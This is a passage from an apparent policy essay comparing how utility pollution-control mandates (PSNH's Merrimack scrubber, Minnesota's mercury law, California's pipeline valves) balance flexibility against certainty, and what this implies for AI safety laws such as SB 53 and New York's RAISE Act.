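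If anyone may ask for a variance, opponents can file repeated requests to unsettle suppliers, and a company can claim difficulty to avoid an expensive requirement. Minnesota's law limits this by making the utility prove that equipment is unavailable or that circumstances are extraordinary. The commission can extend the deadline for final installation by no more than 12 months.

California's law on gas pipeline valves gives the commission more control. The valves close automatically or by remote control, so an operator can stop the gas after a rupture without sending someone to the site. Under the law, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Public Utilities Code*, the commission must require the valves on certain pipelines that cross active earthquake faults or run through areas where a rupture could do great harm, but only if it decides they are necessary to protect the public. It can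 change an operator's plan for where the valves go and allow variations consistent with public safety. It must also let the operator recover all reasonably incurred costs.

California's law is close to New Hampshire's, except that the commission can decide whether the equipment is needed. The company keeps its right to repayment, so investors lose little certainty. If New Hampshire's law had included the same condition, the state's commission could have reconsidered the scrubber in September 2008, when PSNH had spent about 2 percent of the new estimate. The disadvantage is a weaker deadline. California's law requires the commission to set timelines and get valves installed "as quickly as is reasonably possible", but gives no date. An understaffed commission, or one too close to the company, could also decide that few valves are necessary.

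### Cost triggers and reopeners

A cost trigger set 25 percent above the original $250 million estimate could have stopped PSNH at a much better time. It would have applied once the estimate passed $312.5 million. The commission could then have compared alternatives in the fall of 2008, with about $447 million still unspent.

It might still have approved the scrubber, because PSNH's analysis that summer favored it. The trigger would have responded to construction costs, but the plant's future depended more on fuel prices. Legislators could also have tied a review to gas prices, but only if they knew how much the project depended on those prices.

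Long warned the commission that contractors would hold their prices only briefly. Even a short delay could disrupt the whole schedule, because the chimney's shell had to go up before crews could safely work nearby. A pause is worth its cost if

p × S > D,

where p is the chance that the review finds a better course, S is the saving if it does, and D is the cost of waiting. Suppose a 90-day pause raised the price of the remaining work by 5 percent, or about $22 million, and a better course would save $100 million. The pause would be worthwhile if the chance of finding one was above 22 percent. If the delay also meant more pollution, D would be higher. At Merrimack the company had almost five years until its deadline, so a short pause did not have to delay the mercury cuts required by law.

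Senate Bill 152 would have paused the project for 90 days in early 2009 while the commission decided whether the scrubber was "the least-cost means" of cutting mercury. According to NH Business Review, the bill's business supporters had put up $100,000 for preparatory work so that the review could finish on time. Long suspected the supporters of trying to make the project too expensive by delaying it. Any pause carries that risk, and a fixed time limit helps only if the project resumes automatically when the limit passes.

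Companies can defeat a cost trigger as well. They can start with an inflated estimate, or sign the main contracts before publishing a higher one. PSNH expected to sign its contracts less than a month after its parent company disclosed the $457 million figure. A trigger should therefore apply as soon as the company receives a new estimate, not when the company publishes that estimate.

New Hampshire's law already required PSNH to test other mercury controls, but good results could only earn the company credits. With a reopener, those results could have led to a review of the scrubber requirement. Evidence was also coming from other plants. Kohlasch and colleagues cite an industry inventory from March 2009 in which 98 of 100 mercury projects at utility boilers used carbon. The inventory may leave out scrubbers that companies bought mainly for sulfur, so it could overstate carbon's lead. The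 inventory might have justified a review even with $128 million already spent, but changing the decision would probably have required a successful test at Merrimack and another way to cut sulfur.

Whoever designs a test can influence the result, for example by choosing an easy type of coal or a short trial. Suppliers will also charge more if a test could cancel their order. Minnesota's agency must revise each plant's air permit every five years in light of technical advances, but it can only recommend new equipment. This protects utilities from having to buy a second device soon after the first, but a much better device may go unused. Regulators can be stricter where upgrades are cheap, as they often are for software such as TCAS II.

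### Reports, independent tests and expiry dates

PSNH already had to report to legislators every year. Long's summary of the first report, from June 2007, covers engineering, purchasing, permits and site work but gives no cost figure. The company made its second report on June 18, 2008, seven weeks before its parent disclosed the new estimate to investors.

Under a stronger duty to report, legislators could have learned in early 2009 how much the project depended on gas prices, while about $329 million in costs was still avoidable. That might have changed some votes. Regular updates cost little compared with a pause in construction, but a company can bury bad news in a long filing or skip the analysis. A fixed schedule makes a missing update obvious. Legislators could also make the company bear any costs it incurs after missing an update, which would remove its financial reason to avoid the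 analysis.

Minnesota adopted a schedule of this kind in 2010. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Utility Option*, a section that in practice applied only to Minnesota Power, the company had to report every July on the federal rules it expected and its possible responses, including closing the plant or switching it to cleaner fuel. It also had to analyze how each response would affect customers. The duty ended once the company filed its plan for Boswell 4. The later court ruling shows the limit of reporting alone, since the agency did not have to assess the gas alternative the company described.

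An independent engineer could have asked in September 2008 why the original estimate included no guarantee of mercury removal. The answer might have helped the commission judge the new price, but it would not have stopped the project unless someone had the power to act on it. The choice of engineer also matters, because a consultant who hopes for more work from the company may be less critical of it.

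Outside experts also make their own assumptions. Synapse Energy Economics, a consulting firm, estimated that power from Merrimack could cost 11.0 to 14.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, against PSNH's figure of 10.0 cents. But Synapse assumed higher carbon dioxide prices under a federal trading system that Congress never created. Direct measurements leave less room for such disputes. Sherco had a continuous mercury monitor in its stack from July 2007, while PSNH relied on occasional tests.

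An expiry date could have done more than any report. If the requirement had been due to lapse in the spring of 2009, PSNH would have needed both chambers to renew it, rather than only one to block a change. PSNH had already spent $128 million by then. But an expiry date also gives suppliers and lenders a reason to hold back, and a company may rush to sign contracts before the vote. Exempting projects already under construction would give it more reason to rush.

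Legislators may also renew a law out of habit. Minnesota's 2006 act extended a separate provision on recovering pollution-control costs that was due to expire in seven weeks. The new date was more than seven years away.

### Scrubber patents before and after 1990

The form of a mandate can also affect what engineers invent. Popp (2001) studied this in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, using patents and data from coal plants. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act required most new coal plants to use scrubbers, generally to remove 90 percent of their sulfur dioxide. In 1990 Congress repealed that requirement and introduced tradable permits, so a plant that cut its emissions further could sell the permits it did not need.

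Patents granted before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run, but only those granted during the 1990s also helped them remove more sulfur. The number of patents did not rise after the law changed, so the difference was in what inventors worked on. Under the old rule, a plant gained nothing by removing more sulfur than the law required, and regulators might have responded by tightening the standard. Once plants could choose their own method, many did not use a scrubber. Popp cites an estimate that scrubbers accounted for about 45 percent of the emission cuts in 1995, with the rest coming from fuel switching, mainly to low-sulfur coal.

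This is a comparison of two periods, and other things changed between them. Patents also vary widely in value. Still, the results suggest that a law should reward companies for doing better than the minimum. A law that names a device can do this too. New Hampshire gave PSNH credits for removing more than 80 percent of the mercury, and Minnesota's commission could allow utilities higher returns for removing more than 90 percent.

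Strict requirements can also encourage invention. Hounshell and co-authors examined patents for equipment that controls nitrogen oxides in Japan, Germany and the United States, and found that innovation came only after governments adopted stringent rules. A company that expects to get a variance easily has less reason to pay for research.

### How flexible rules get weakened

A flexible deadline can easily slip, as Minnesota's did. In 2010 the legislature gave Minnesota Power until the end of 2018 to reach the 90 percent goal, four years after the original deadline. Xcel submitted its Sherco plan in December 2010, almost a year after the date set in the 2006 act. By contrast, PSNH, which was required to install a specific device, finished early.

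The burden of proof can matter as much as the standard. As Popp describes, companies seeking certain federal air permits in the 1970s and 1980s had to use the "best available control technology", but they could reject a stricter option because of its cost or, in areas with high unemployment, because it would lead to job losses. In 1987 EPA told them to start with the strictest technology and show why it was infeasible before considering a weaker one.

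Broad duties for AI companies face similar pressure. In May 2024, Colorado passed a law requiring developers of high-risk AI systems to use "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, March 2026) reported that the state had delayed the law until at least June 2026, so nobody could yet judge its effects.

These problems are a good reason to set separate requirements for the device and the result. A law could keep its mercury limit and final date in force while regulators reconsidered the scrubber. A company that wanted a weaker limit would then have to make a separate case for it, beyond showing that the scrubber was a poor choice.

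### Published safety frameworks for AI

Schuett and colleagues recommend that AI regulation start mostly with broad principles, and they say it should probably become more specific over time. A principle might require advanced AI systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. For each of nine safety practices, including red-teaming, security controls and marking AI-generated content, they ask how specific the requirement should be and who should specify it. A legislature could, for example, put a lasting duty in the law and leave technical methods to a regulator or standards body that can revise them.

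Their advice rests on seven assumptions:

- AI risks are poorly understood and changing quickly.
- Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and access to information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
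- Developers can cope with some regulatory uncertainty.

The changing evidence on sparse autoencoders supports the assumption that safety practices are at an early stage. The assumptions about incentives and expertise are harder to square with a flexible approach, because companies with poor incentives need close supervision, and regulators may not know enough to provide it. Schuett and colleagues therefore want governments to build regulators' capacity urgently. They also accept that a system with more rules might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

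California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to publish frameworks explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Neither law names a safety technique. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026) compares the two laws.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
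| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Whistleblower protection | Explicit | Not addressed |

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to monitor its models with sparse autoencoders. If it later learned that simpler detectors worked better, it could revise the framework and switch without a change in the law. In New York, it would have to publish the revision and justify it within 30 days if a change to the model had prompted it.

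A company can also use this freedom to promise less. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that under SB 53, a developer can drop a commitment by publishing a new policy, or commit to almost nothing from the start. The law requires companies to keep their promises but includes no systematic way to verify that they do. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use.

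The group argued that SB 53 would be a poor model for a federal law, but acknowledged that California's legislature can update the law more easily than Congress could. Even so, the lack of verification is a serious gap. PSNH's reports to legislators show that a reporting duty may accomplish little if nobody checks what the company leaves out.

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger AI bill than the law Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The original bill required companies to use reasonable safeguards and avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The signed law relies mainly on disclosure, according to Bloomberg Government. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If developers learned to build equally dangerous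 models with less computing, those models would fall outside the law until legislators changed the threshold.

Independent testing could address part of the verification problem without writing a particular technique into law. Each developer could choose its own safeguards, and an outside evaluator could try to get dangerous requests past them. Legislators in Illinois and Michigan have introduced bills that include third-party audits. An auditor could check whether a company had followed its published framework even if experts disagreed about the best methods. But to judge whether the framework was good enough, the auditor would need a minimum standard, which SB 53 does not set.
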